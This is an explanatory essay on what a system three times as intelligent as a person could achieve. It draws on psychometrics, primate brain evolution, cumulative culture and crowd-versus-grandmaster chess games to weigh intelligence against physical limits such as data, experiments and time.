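# What a system three times as intelligent as a person could do that one person cannot, and what physical constraints would still limit it

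## What "three times as intelligent" can mean

Superintelligence usually means a system that far exceeds people in nearly all cognitive work. Many arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could end in catastrophe start from such a system and rest on the premise that power over the world rises steeply with intelligence. This premise is easier to examine for a system only moderately more intelligent than a person, say three times. Could it do things that no number of ordinary people could do, or would it only do sooner what enough people could do anyway? And how far would the physical world limit what it could do, however well it thinks?

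How much warning people would get depends on whether a modest lead in intelligence is decisive. If it is, the first systems slightly beyond human level are already dangerous. If it is not, many people working together can, for a time, still check and stop a system more intelligent than any one of them.

Writers on both sides of the debate about superintelligence tend to assume an answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, concede in *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on their book's website, that intelligence is not a single quantity and that gains in it can run into bottlenecks. But they argue that animal intelligence is not a single quantity either, and humans still far outclass chimpanzees. This comparison is evidence that some gap in intelligence is decisive, but it doesn't show how large the gap must be. On the sceptical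 side, *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that the biggest problem with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is its treatment of what intelligence is. The AI researcher François Chollet holds that intelligence has a ceiling, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, prefers to ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence" for each task.

The figure three is a stipulation. No instrument measures intelligence in units that can be multiplied by three, so "three times as intelligent" needs a definition.

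### Why IQ does not supply the number

The intelligence quotient (IQ) was originally a child's mental age divided by the child's actual age, times 100. On that formula, a four-year-old who performed like a twelve-year-old would have an IQ of 300, and "three times as intelligent" would have a literal meaning, though only for children. Modern tests instead set the average of a reference population at 100 and each standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) at 15 points, so a score shows where a person stands relative to that population. A score of 300 would be more than thirteen standard deviations above the mean. If scores followed the bell curve that far out, fewer than one person in 10^39 would reach it, and only about 10^11 people have ever lived.

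The psychologist Richard Haier (2014) points out in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)* that someone with an IQ of 130 is in the top 2% of the population but is not 30% smarter than someone with an IQ of 100, because the scale has no true zero. He adds that a rise from 100 to 103 is not the same as a rise from 133 to 136, though he still calls IQ an interval scale. *A Misuse of IQ Scores* treats IQ as at best an ordinal scale, which ranks people without fixing the distances between them. Neither kind of scale permits ratios, so the disagreement doesn't matter here.

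Counting right answers can't show that one person is three times as intelligent as another, because some questions are harder than others. In 1904 the psychologist Edward Thorndike looked at a spelling test that counted every word equally. Of about 120 children, 30 misspelled "certainly" and one misspelled "because". A child who spells three times as many words correctly may have been given easier words.

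### Speed, resources and odds

Three readings of "three times" do have a definite meaning, and they come apart quickly.

**Threefold speed** means that the system thinks like a capable person, but three times as fast. Time has a true zero, so the ratio is meaningful. Haier recounts that the psychologist Arthur Jensen wanted to replace intelligence scores with response times in milliseconds for this reason. A system with threefold speed does thirty years of thinking in ten, but only its thinking speeds up. If a ten-year project consists of two years of thought and eight years of waiting for experiments, threefold speed shortens it to eight years and eight months. The experiments are the bottleneck, the input that limits the whole project however much the other inputs improve.

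**Threefold resources** means three times the brain tissue or computing power behind each thought. This too is an exact ratio, but it measures only inputs, and the results depend on the task and on how well the system uses the extra resources. In a blind search where every further step doubles the number of possibilities, three times the computing power reaches about one and a half steps further. Better methods can achieve far more. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, notes that brute-force search fails almost everywhere outside toy problems and that advances come from searching more efficiently. It also estimates that the AI industry's effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that pace the total triples in under six months, so a threefold increase in resources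 is small by the industry's standards.

**Threefold odds** means that the system's odds of success on a task are three times a capable person's. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If the person has a 50% chance of success, their odds are 1, so the system's odds are 3, which is a 75% chance.

This reading comes from the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch devised to free test scores from the accident of who took the test and which questions it contained. Wright (1992), in *Rasch Model derived from Ratio-Scale Counts*, sets out the steps. Imagine a standard person who has an even chance on a standard question. Your ability, *b*, is your odds of success on that standard question. A question's difficulty, *d*, is the standard person's odds of failing it. Rasch combined the two by division. If *p* is your chance of answering correctly, then

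*p* / (1 − *p*) = *b* / *d*

and taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = *B* − *D*

where *B* and *D* are the logarithms of ability and difficulty. Log-odds of success equal ability minus difficulty. Now compare two people on the same question. The difficulty cancels, and the ratio of their odds is the ratio of their abilities, on an easy question and a hard one alike. Linacre (2000), in *The Rasch Model derived from E.L. Thorndike's (1904) Criteria*, shows that the model follows from demanding exactly this independence from the choice of questions. "Three times as able" therefore means adding ln 3, about 1.1, to *B*. Working psychologists already use such a step: on the W scale, which Individual Psychometrics' *Relative Proficiency* describes, a lead of ten points turns an even chance into exactly 75%.

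Threefold odds is a smaller lead than "three times as intelligent" suggests. In *Sample-free Test Calibration and Person Measurement*, the psychometrician Benjamin Wright applied the model to 976 beginning law students who answered 48 reading comprehension questions. A student who got 33 right had about seven times the ability of one who got 15 right. The students' log-abilities had a standard deviation of 0.9 to 1.0, so threefold odds is a little over one standard deviation, roughly the lead that a student in the top seventh or top tenth of that class has over the average student. By this measure, it is common for one person to be "three times as intelligent" as a colleague, at least in a single skill.

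The effect of tripling the odds also depends on the person's initial chance of success. A 10% chance becomes 25%, a 90% chance becomes about 96%, and one chance in a million becomes three in a million. The gain can build up over long tasks. Someone who gets each of twenty steps right 90% of the time, and cannot fix mistakes, finishes the whole task 12% of the time. Tripling the odds at every step raises that to 48%, which is a nearly sevenfold increase in the odds of finishing. The definition above applies the factor of three to the whole task, so applying it to each step assumes a much stronger system.

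The model gives everyone some chance, however small, of answering every question, so defining "three times as intelligent" as threefold odds rules out a system that can do what people have no chance of doing. Defining it as threefold resources leaves open the empirical question of whether extra brain tissue or computing power could make possible a thought that was out of reach before.

### Bostrom's three forms and the Legg-Hutter score

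Bostrom divides superintelligence into three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system", in the words of the EA Forum's entry on the term. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. Bostrom compares this difference in quality to the one between humans and other animals.

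Thinking three times as fast is a weak version of speed superintelligence, and a team of three people is a very weak version of collective superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter, illustrates the difference with a search for a fact on the internet. In its example, a person running at ten times normal speed finds the fact ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once find it only somewhat sooner. A fast mind can do a team's work by taking the parts of a task in turn, but a team can't match the fast mind on a task whose parts must be done one after another. A team does have the advantage of variety, since its members know different things and make different mistakes.

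When most people call someone a genius, they mean the quality of that person's thinking. The same guide notes that it is "not obvious how to multiply qualitative intelligence by a particular factor". The factor of three can be applied indirectly, either to the resources that go into the thinking or to the odds that the result is right.

Bostrom adds that each form of superintelligence could in time build the others, so their indirect reach is the same even though their direct reach differs. A claim that a system "cannot" do something therefore means little without a deadline.

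The most ambitious attempt at a single scale is the score that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They picture an agent that acts in an environment, receives observations, and collects rewards that never total more than 1. Its expected total in environment μ is V(μ). The score is the sum of these totals over every environment that a computer could simulate, with more weight on the simple ones:

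score = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ)

Here K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the weight. This follows Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data.

This scale has a zero, the score of an agent that never earns any reward, so "three times the score" is mathematically meaningful. But tripling a person's score would be impossible if people already earned more than a third of the maximum, which belongs to AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer can run. Nobody can check whether they do, because the score is uncomputable. It also depends so heavily on the reference computer used to define the length of a program that Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, call it "entirely subjective". *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025)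 accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The score is still useful for picturing intelligence as a continuum with a maximum, and Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, say that they use it for grounding and not literally.

One of Legg and Hutter's examples shows how an environment can limit the value of intelligence. A player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to say "one" every time, which wins half the rounds. Guessing at random wins a third, so no player, however intelligent, can expect to win more than one and a half times as often as a random guesser. If the coins are biased, a player who notices can gain more, by an amount that depends on how many tosses the player has seen.

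### Replaceable by numbers

A task is replaceable by numbers if enough ordinary experts, well organised and with the same tools and data, could finish it in the time that matters. The same test applies to every case, from the human brain to the seizure of power, and each of its conditions is needed. Without the limits on time and tools, every task would pass, since people could invent a superintelligence and use it to do the task. Genewein and colleagues also rule this out in their own definitions.

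Two or three people can match a system that has three times one person's odds of finding the correct answer. Suppose that anyone can recognise a correct answer on sight and that people fail independently of one another. If two people each have an even chance of finding the answer, at least one of them will find it 75% of the time, the same as the system. Three people do at least as well as the system whatever each person's chance of success, *p*, because all three fail with probability (1 − *p*)³, which is never more than the system's chance of failure, (1 − *p*) / (1 + 2*p*).

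Both suppositions can fail. If nobody can tell the right answer from the wrong ones, the group may have the solution and not know it. And people who trained on the same textbooks tend to miss the same idea, so a thousandth person adds little to what the first ten found. AISafety.info, a project that writes introductions to AI risk, says that ten thousand average physicists "would probably fail where Einstein succeeded" in inventing general relativity. That is a guess, since nobody has run the experiment. A commenter under *Superintelligence 5* gives the contrary example of James Watson and Francis Crick, who were racing rivals to find the structure of DNA, and thinks anyone with the right tools would have found it within months. AISafety.info also says that no number of people could write an operating system in one minute, which is true because the work has to be done in sequence.

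Definitions of superintelligence have moved towards this test. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses "any man however clever", in a passage that Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* reprints. Genewein and colleagues compare superintelligence with organisations rather than individuals. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at about the median human level on most cognitive tasks. They define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. It must do so on virtually every kind of task, in perhaps a tenth of the time.

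A threefold advantage falls far short of that standard. Ten thousand experts, the low end of "tens of thousands", do 100,000 years of work in ten years. A system with threefold speed does thirty years of work in the same decade, or three in the single year that the tenfold speed-up would allow. Years of work do not add up neatly, and large groups waste much of their effort, but the experts would have to waste more than 99.9% of theirs for the system to match them. Software can also narrow the gap by running thousands of copies of itself, but then most of the advantage comes from the number of copies, not from the threefold lead of each one.

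### What thinking does not remove

Even ASI is "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", according to Genewein and colleagues. They list six kinds of limit: the laws of physics, including the speed of light and the energy needed for computing; the fact that the world runs in real time; the time and resources needed to move matter; incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurement; problems that demand too much computation; and questions that are logically unanswerable. They warn that it is hard to tell from such a list whether a particular feat, such as a cure for ageing, is possible. Judging that requires looking at particular tasks. The limits below matter most in the cases ahead. The last of them, the resistance of other people, is not a separate item on DeepMind's list.

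| Limit | How it binds | Where it is clearest |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Reasoning cannot recover what the observations do not contain | Physical laws |
| Computation | Possibilities multiply faster than the power to examine them | Mathematics, molecules |
| Chaos | Small errors of measurement grow exponentially, so forecasts fail after a limited time | Weather |
| Duration of experiments | Cells grow and patients respond at their own pace | Drugs |
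| Materials and energy | Factories, chips and power stations take years to build | AI research |
| Other people's resistance | Opponents notice, adapt and refuse | Seizing power |

A better thinker can often reduce the effect of a limit without removing it. A chemist who guesses well needs fewer trials, though each takes just as long, and a physicist who chooses the right measurements needs fewer of them. How much a threefold advantage helps therefore depends on how much of the waiting and measuring was avoidable.

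## Chimpanzees and humans

Chimpanzees and bonobos are humans' closest living relatives. The human line separated from theirs around six million years ago, and the human brain is now about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. Comparing humans with chimpanzees is the nearest thing in nature to a test of what tripling a brain's resources does. Humans have landed on the Moon, while chimpanzees crack nuts with stones, but researchers disagree about how much of this difference the extra brain tissue explains.

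### How much more brain a human has

A chimpanzee's brain weighs about 420 grams and a human's about 1,350 (Hofman, 2014, *Evolution of the human brain*). Comparing brains by weight can be misleading when the species are distantly related. An elephant's brain is two to three times as heavy as a human's, yet *The elephant brain in numbers* (2014) reports 5.6 billion neurons in its cortex, the folded outer layer that handles much of perception and reasoning. That is fewer than the estimate for a chimpanzee.

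Among primates, brain weight is a better guide to the number of neurons. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons by turning brain tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei. She explains in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) that a primate brain with ten times as many neurons is ten or eleven times as large, while a rodent brain with ten times as many is 35 times as large. A rodent brain of human size would have about 12 billion neurons. The human brain has about 86 billion, roughly as many as expected for a primate brain of its size, so she calls it "a scaled-up primate brain".

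Both neuron figures are uncertain. She predicted the chimpanzee's 28 billion from this proportionality rather than counting them, and the human figure comes from only four brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculates that four brains only narrow the male average to between 73 and 99 billion. A second laboratory used the same method on the brains of five elderly women and got an average between 61 and 73 billion, and nobody has explained the discrepancy. The lightest of those five brains had more neurons than the heaviest, 72 billion compared with 63 billion.

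| | Chimpanzee | Human | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain weight | 420 g | 1,350 g | 3.2 |
| Neurons, whole brain | 28 billion (predicted) | 86 billion (averages from 61 to 99) | 3.1 (2.2 to 3.5) |
| Neurons, cortex | 8 billion (estimated) | 16 billion (study averages from 10 to 21) | 2 (1.3 to 2.6) |

The ranges leave out the uncertainty in the chimpanzee estimates, so the true uncertainty is larger. "Threefold" is reasonable for the whole brain, but twofold is a better figure for the cortex, and *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* (2024) also gives that figure.

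*The uniqueness of the human brain* (2024) compares three studies, and in each one the number of cortical neurons varied between people by 100% or more. Some of that variation may be measurement error. If most of it is real, some healthy people have twice as many cortical neurons as others without any comparable difference in ability. An average human has about twice as many as a chimpanzee, so the number of neurons alone would then be a poor explanation of the difference in ability between the species.

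### The argument that quantity became quality

No number of chimpanzees could build a spacecraft. To divide the work, the builders must describe parts that do not exist yet and check each other's results. Chimpanzees can do neither, so adding more of them would provide more strength but would not help them design one. The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. If that difference made spacecraft possible, another threefold increase might allow thoughts that no number of people could have. Bostrom's idea of a quality superintelligence draws on the same comparison.

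Yudkowsky (2008), in *My Childhood Role Model*, adds that people misjudge the scale of intelligence because they only deal with other people. To them, it seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein. Yudkowsky thinks this distance is tiny compared with the one between the village idiot and a chimpanzee, who could not tell the two humans apart. He supports the claim that the two humans are close by noting that both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. But chimpanzees have all three as well, so the list does not explain the larger gap between them and humans.

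Part of the gap between chimpanzees and humans probably comes from brain design. According to Hofman, the human prefrontal cortex differs from that of other primates more in organisation than in relative size, with a disproportionate share of long-range wiring. Yudkowsky argues for the same conclusion from evolution, as Kaj Sotala reports in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016). Brain size responds quickly to natural selection, so if only size mattered, evolution would have got from chimpanzee-level to human intelligence much sooner. The comparison therefore probably overstates what tripling resources alone would do, because humans gained both more brain tissue and better wiring.

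### Knowledge accumulated over generations

No single human could build a spacecraft either. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that individual humans are not very good at solving unfamiliar problems but are extremely good at copying each other. Each generation learns most of what the previous one knew and adds a little, so after many generations people have tools and methods that none of them could have invented alone. Researchers call this process cumulative culture.

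Henrich's best evidence comes from capable people who lost access to that knowledge. In 1845 Sir John Franklin led two ships into the Canadian Arctic, where ice trapped them near King William Island. All 129 men died, in a region where the Netsilik Inuit had raised families for generations. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior. They made flour from nardoo, a fern the local Yandruwandha people ate, but probably without the preparation that disables an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. Both men died. Their companion John King, whom the Yandruwandha took in, survived.

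Local people can lose this knowledge as well. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older members of an isolated Inuit group in north-west Greenland. The survivors' brains and surroundings had not changed, but they no longer knew how to make kayaks or bows. They went without them for about forty years, until other Inuit arrived and taught them.

Franklin's crew of more than a hundred men had equipment and time, but still did not reinvent what the Inuit knew. *Limits to Learning*, an essay that builds on Henrich, takes the Arctic disasters as evidence that intelligence depends on data and that no amount of thought can replace it. The disasters support this only partly. Some of Franklin's problem was physical, because his crew needed far more food than a small Inuit band. A more intelligent commander might also have seen the value of asking the Inuit. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen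 later spent two winters on the same island, learned about clothing and sledging from the Netsilik, and returned home.

### Toddlers against apes

If humans differ from apes mainly in how they learn from others, small children should do no better than apes at physical problems and much better at social ones. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested this by giving the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Ten tasks were physical, such as tracking a reward under moving cups, picking the larger of two quantities or choosing a tool that works, and six were social, such as copying a solution after a demonstration or following someone's gaze.

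On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees both succeeded 68% of the time and orangutans 59%. On the social tasks, the children scored 74%, the chimpanzees 36% and the orangutans 33%. A child of that age already has a brain more than twice the size of a chimpanzee's, yet the children did no better than the chimpanzees on the physical tasks. According to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020), Herrmann's team concluded that the results did not support the idea that humans simply have more general intelligence.

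Later work makes the equal scores on physical tasks less informative. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tasks to 18 macaques and baboons, which did about as well as the apes. The brain of a rhesus macaque, a close relative of the macaques tested, weighs less than a quarter of a chimpanzee's. Ravens, whose brains weigh about 15 grams, also scored about as well as the apes. A test on which ravens, monkeys, apes and toddlers score similarly probably doesn't measure what separates them. The gap in social skill may also be smaller than the scores suggest. Only the children faced an experimenter of their own species, and *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* (2020) describes chimpanzees who look towards the place where a person wrongly believes an object to be.

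Raising a chimpanzee in human culture is a better test of its intelligence than comparing it with human adults, who have had decades of that culture. In the 1970s the psychologist Herbert Terrace placed a young chimpanzee, Nim, with a human family and had teachers train him in sign language. Nim learned about 125 signs but, Terrace concluded, no grammar. Nim's case suggests that chimpanzees lack some of the ability needed to absorb human knowledge, even when people offer it to them, and that *Limits to Learning* is wrong to put the difference in individual intelligence between the two species at "small to none".

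### How a small advantage could make a large difference

The two accounts fit together if the human brain's main advantage was to make knowledge accumulate. A simple model shows how a modest improvement could do this. Suppose that a group knows *K* techniques, that the next generation learns a share *f* of them, and that it invents *g* new techniques for every one its parents knew. Then

next generation's *K* = ( *f* + *g* ) × *K*

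Suppose each generation passes on a fraction *f* of its techniques and invents new ones equal to a fraction *g* of its stock. If *f* + *g* is below 1, knowledge dwindles however large the group was at the start, and if it is above 1, knowledge grows without end. With *g* at 0.05 and *f* at 0.9, the sum is 0.95 and the stock shrinks by 5% a generation. Tripling the odds that a technique gets passed on, from 9 to 1 to 27 to 1, raises *f* to 0.964 and the sum to 1.014, so knowledge doubles about every 49 generations. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a threefold advantage can have an effect that no number of less able individuals could match, provided it raises *f* + *g* above 1.

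Using the same model, Herculano-Houzel estimates that Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis*, an earlier human species, had 76 to 90 billion neurons, within the modern range. They lived for hundreds of thousands of years without building a city. Building spacecraft required a human brain, but it also required thousands of generations of trial and error.

Knowledge may even be why human brains grew so large. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* (2021) contrasts two theories of why they grew so quickly. One is that people competed to outwit each other. The other is that people had more and more to learn, which favoured larger brains, which could then hold more knowledge. Herculano-Houzel's work on energy fits the second theory. A billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day, and modern humans have 60 billion more neurons than an ancestor with an orangutan-sized brain, so they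 need another 360 kilocalories a day. An ape on a raw diet probably could not find that much extra food. Cooking, which people have to learn, made it possible to get enough energy.

### Deutsch's argument that there is no second jump

People have already crossed the threshold at which knowledge accumulates, so a more intelligent system would have to cross another one to surpass them as they surpassed chimpanzees. The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that no such threshold exists. Given enough time and memory, every computer above a low level of complexity can run any program that another computer can. Deutsch holds that minds made a similar jump and that people are "universal explainers", able to create an explanation of anything that has one. In his view, anything that people could not understand even with unlimited time and memory would have no explanation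 for another being to understand, and believing in it would be like believing in the supernatural. That leaves only speed and memory to improve, and technology can improve both for people too.

*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* starts from a similar premise, although its author is pessimistic about controlling AI. The essay argues that humans can model any mathematical object because they can bundle many details into one idea. For example, they can think of a mass of traders as a market, or a long series of chess moves as a strategy.

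Deutsch's argument is weakest where it moves from computation to explanation. Anyone patient enough can carry out a program by hand, but carrying out steps is different from thinking of them. A clerk could check every line of general relativity without being able to invent it. It is also unclear who counts as a universal explainer. Many adults would never master quantum mechanics in a normal lifetime. If they still count, the term is a poor guide to what a person can do in practice.

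Time is the other problem. A person who did one arithmetic operation a second, without sleep, would need about 30 million years to do what a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second does in one second. The person could in principle do whatever the chip does, but nobody could wait for the result. Deutsch's argument is much stronger when the system is only three times as fast as a person, because for many problems people can wait three times as long for an answer.

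### Chollet's upper bound

Chollet reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. In an earlier essay he argued that an intelligence explosion is impossible, and MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) responded to it. In March 2026 he wrote that intelligence is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". The ratio is how efficiently a system turns experience into models that work in new situations. Improving it is like making a ball rounder, which hardly matters once the ball is nearly round. Chollet accepts that even clever people fall a little short of the bound and that machines will have more speed and memory, but he thinks people can get most of those advantages from tools.

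There must be a limit to how much anyone can learn from a given set of observations, but nobody has measured how close people are to it. Human variation gives some reason to doubt that they are close. Among Wright's law students, a threefold lead in odds was only a little more than one standard deviation. If everyone were near the limit, one would expect them to differ less, at least in skills where the limit is the same for all.

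Human brains may also have stopped growing because large heads make birth dangerous and neurons use a lot of energy, neither of which is a limit on intelligence itself. A brain with three times as many neurons as ours would use about 1,550 kilocalories a day, half of its owner's total. Hofman doubts that either limit is decisive now. More of the brain's growth can happen after birth, and in his account heat and energy alone would not stop it from growing until it was at least ten times its present size.

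Hofman considers wiring the tighter limit. If every unit in a network connects to every other, 10 units need 90 connections and 30 units need 870, almost ten times as many. Real brains avoid this by connecting each region to only some of the others, but long-range fibres still take up a growing share of the space as brains get larger. They fill about a third of a human brain and would fill half of one twice the size. Signals also have further to travel in a larger brain. In Hofman's model, processing power peaks at a volume of about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times that of today's human brain, which already has two-thirds of the maximum processing power. A 1995 model that he cites puts humans 20% to 30% below the optimum. On these estimates, enlarging the human brain to the best possible size would increase its processing power by only a quarter to a half.

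Machines do not share these limits. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another page on Yudkowsky and Soares's website, compares neurons, which fire at most about a hundred times a second, with transistors, which switch billions of times a second. Even if imitating one nerve signal took a thousand switches in a row, a machine could run through human-style thoughts 10,000 times faster than a brain. This estimate describes the speed that hardware permits, not the speed of any existing system. Deutsch and Chollet agree that speed can improve.

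### Room above human expertise

A harder problem for Chollet is that tools may not make up for a small working memory, the handful of items a person can keep in mind at once. Towell argues in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* (2026) that they do not. You can write 500 variables in a notebook, but you still have to think about how they relate a few at a time, and you will miss any pattern that appears only when all of them are considered together. Towell's example is AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. But AlphaFold is itself a tool that people built, so it is better evidence that unaided thought is limited than that tools can't make up for the limit.

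Sotala tries to estimate how much room there is to improve on human thinking. He cites the psychologist Gary Klein, who found that experts usually consider about three causes and six steps when they imagine how a situation will unfold. One professor in Klein's study forecast Poland's move to a market economy from inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate. The forecast was fairly accurate, though unemployment rose more slowly than the professor expected because the government was reluctant to close failing plants. Less expert people named only two of these causes and could not work out a sequence of events.

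A mind that could hold nine causes at once instead of three could consider 36 pairs of causes instead of three, so tripling working memory would allow much richer models. People can program a computer to handle thousands of variables, but someone must first decide which variables matter and how they interact. Sotala also warns that working memory in a brain, unlike memory in a computer, may depend on telling relevant information from irrelevant, an ability that extra hardware would not provide.

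Sotala's evidence that small gains can matter comes from a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The best participants, whom Tetlock calls superforecasters, predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days ahead. Sotala thinks they probably did not consider vastly more factors than the others. The results show that it is possible to forecast better than the typical forecaster, but the superforecasters were themselves people, and the organisers found them by testing many volunteers. Working in teams improved forecasts further. Groups that select and organise their members well can therefore achieve at least some of the possible improvement over an ordinary person.

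Sotala also describes where greater ability stops helping. Chess masters, test pilots and weather forecasters become experts because they quickly find out whether they were right. Intelligence analysts and stockbrokers often don't, and years of experience improve their judgement much less. A system with three times an analyst's working memory would still have to wait for events to test its forecasts, and the answers to many of the questions analysts face never become known.

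## One strong chess player against many weaker ones

Chess allows a direct test of whether many weaker thinkers can match one stronger one. Both sides see the whole board, so neither lacks information. Nobody has to wait for an experiment or build anything, and the clock is almost the only physical constraint. Chess also has a scale of skill on which "three times" has an exact meaning.

### The Elo formula

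The physicist Arpad Elo devised the rating system that FIDE, the international chess federation, adopted in 1970. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0. If *E* is a player's expected score per game and *D* is the player's rating minus the opponent's, then

*E* / (1 − *E*) = 10^(*D*/400)

The left side is the player's odds of scoring. The formula is the Rasch model again, with an opponent in place of a question and a different unit. Threefold odds correspond to a gap of

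*D* = 400 × log₁₀ 3 ≈ 191 points

and an expected score of 75%. Over a hundred games, the stronger player could reach that score with 75 wins and 25 losses, or with 50 wins and 50 draws.

Every 191 points of rating gap triples the stronger player's odds, so a gap of 382 points means ninefold odds and an expected score of 90%. International masters, who hold the second-highest title in chess, typically have ratings around 2400, and strong grandmasters around 2600. The gap between them is slightly more than one tripling. An ordinary club player rated 1500 is nearly seven triplings below Magnus Carlsen, the world's highest-rated player, who is rated above 2800.

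The formula describes one player against another. It can't tell us how many players rated 2400 it takes to match one rated 2600.

### Crowds against champions

Since 1999, several famous players have each played one game against "the World", a team open to anyone on the internet. The team votes on each of its moves and plays the one with the most votes, even if most people voted for something else.

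| Opponent | People who joined | Moves | Result for the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garry Kasparov, 1999 | more than 50,000 | 62 | Lost |
| Viswanathan Anand, 2024 | 68,969 | 24 | Lost |
| Magnus Carlsen, 2025 | 143,000 | 32 | Drew |
| Levy Rozman, 2025 | 225,054 | 41 | Lost |
| Judit Polgar, 2026 | 77,000 | 27 | Lost |

Kasparov was world champion when Microsoft hosted the first of these games. *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) puts the number of voters at about 5,000. Each side had a day per move. Four coaches aged 14 to 19 each recommended a move independently, and 90% to 95% of voters saw only those recommendations. The rest argued on a bulletin board, where 10 to 20 regulars became respected analysts and several grandmasters joined in. The team openly used computer tools, including a chess program and databases of perfect play for positions with very few pieces left.

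One of the coaches, 15-year-old Irina Krush, built a public tree of possible moves and the best replies anyone had found to them. Nielsen explains in *Kasparov versus the World* that the tree helped the team focus its attention, and notes that Kasparov would ordinarily have beaten Krush easily. The team kept its chances of a draw for more than fifty moves.

The voting went wrong on move 51, when a weak pawn move narrowly won and some people claimed to have stuffed the ballot. Microsoft said this was impossible, but a team member soon disproved that by single-handedly casting 5% of the vote for a different move. On move 54 the crowd pushed a pawn and reached a theoretically lost position. Modern computers indicate that a queen move would have drawn, according to The Spectator's *End of The World* (2024). Four moves later an email failure kept Krush's recommendation off the site, and the crowd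 chose a move that analysts on the bulletin board knew would lose quickly.

Anand, a former world champion, had a much easier time. Green calls the win dominant in *Anand Dominates World In Historic Game*. The crowd had four coaches, three of them international masters, who provided analysis to help people decide, according to Pinhata in *Chess.com Community And Viswanathan Anand Breaks Record In The Largest Chess Game*. The game began on 30 September, according to Black and White India's *You Can Play Vishy Anand in Chesscom Match vs the World* (2024), and ended in October, so each pair of moves took little more than a day. On move 14 the crowd captured a pawn with its queen. The capture also defended one pawn and attacked another, so it is easy to see why people voted for it. But it allowed Anand a crushing attack on its king, and The Spectator points out two stronger moves.

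Before the Carlsen game, Chess.com's *Announcing: Magnus Carlsen vs. The World Match* (2025) predicted that Carlsen would "almost definitely" win. It gave the crowd 24 hours to vote on each move, and Carlsen had the same time, according to Michigan Public (2025). The game used Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns, so memorised openings helped neither side much. Five coaches advised the crowd in the comments.

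TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that the crowd cast 508,000 votes in that game. That is about 16,000 per move, so the average participant voted on only three or four of the 32 moves. On move 5, 35% voted for a bishop move that would have lost a piece, and the better move won by only 700 votes. On move 12, the crowd ignored its coaches and pushed a pawn to attack Carlsen's queen. Carlsen was happy to see the move but later decided it was good. He thought the crowd played "very, very sound chess" and gave him no winning chances after the opening.

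One draw is little evidence of how strong the crowd was. A player rated 191 points below Carlsen faces three-to-one odds and has an expected score of 25%, which a player who never wins would reach by drawing half the games. The result is therefore unsurprising whether the crowd was Carlsen's equal or 191 points weaker.

Later crowds did worse. The largest lost to Rozman, an international master and the only one of the five opponents who is not a grandmaster. Carlsen's odds against a typical international master are more than ten to one, so a crowd as good as Carlsen should rarely lose to a player at that level. Polgar, who had retired more than a decade earlier, had a winning position by move 15, after what TarjeiJS describes as a single strategic mistake in the opening (*Judit Polgar Crushes The World, Checkmates 77,000 Players In 27 Moves*).

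Rensch's *World Champ Draws Match vs World!* gives a higher estimate of a crowd's strength. Earlier games of this kind on Chess.com suggested a strength above 2650. A crowd of more than 5,000 had also just drawn with Anand, then world champion, while he was playing 19 other people. If 2650 is right, Carlsen has odds of roughly three to one against a good crowd. But the estimate doesn't separate the effect of the crowd's size from that of its strong players.

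Some of the voters may also have had computer help. A free phone program now plays better than Carlsen, and anyone could present its moves as their own. The people who voted on move 5 for a move that would lose a piece evidently weren't using one, but a handful of others could have used one and influenced the discussion.

### When a vote beats the voters

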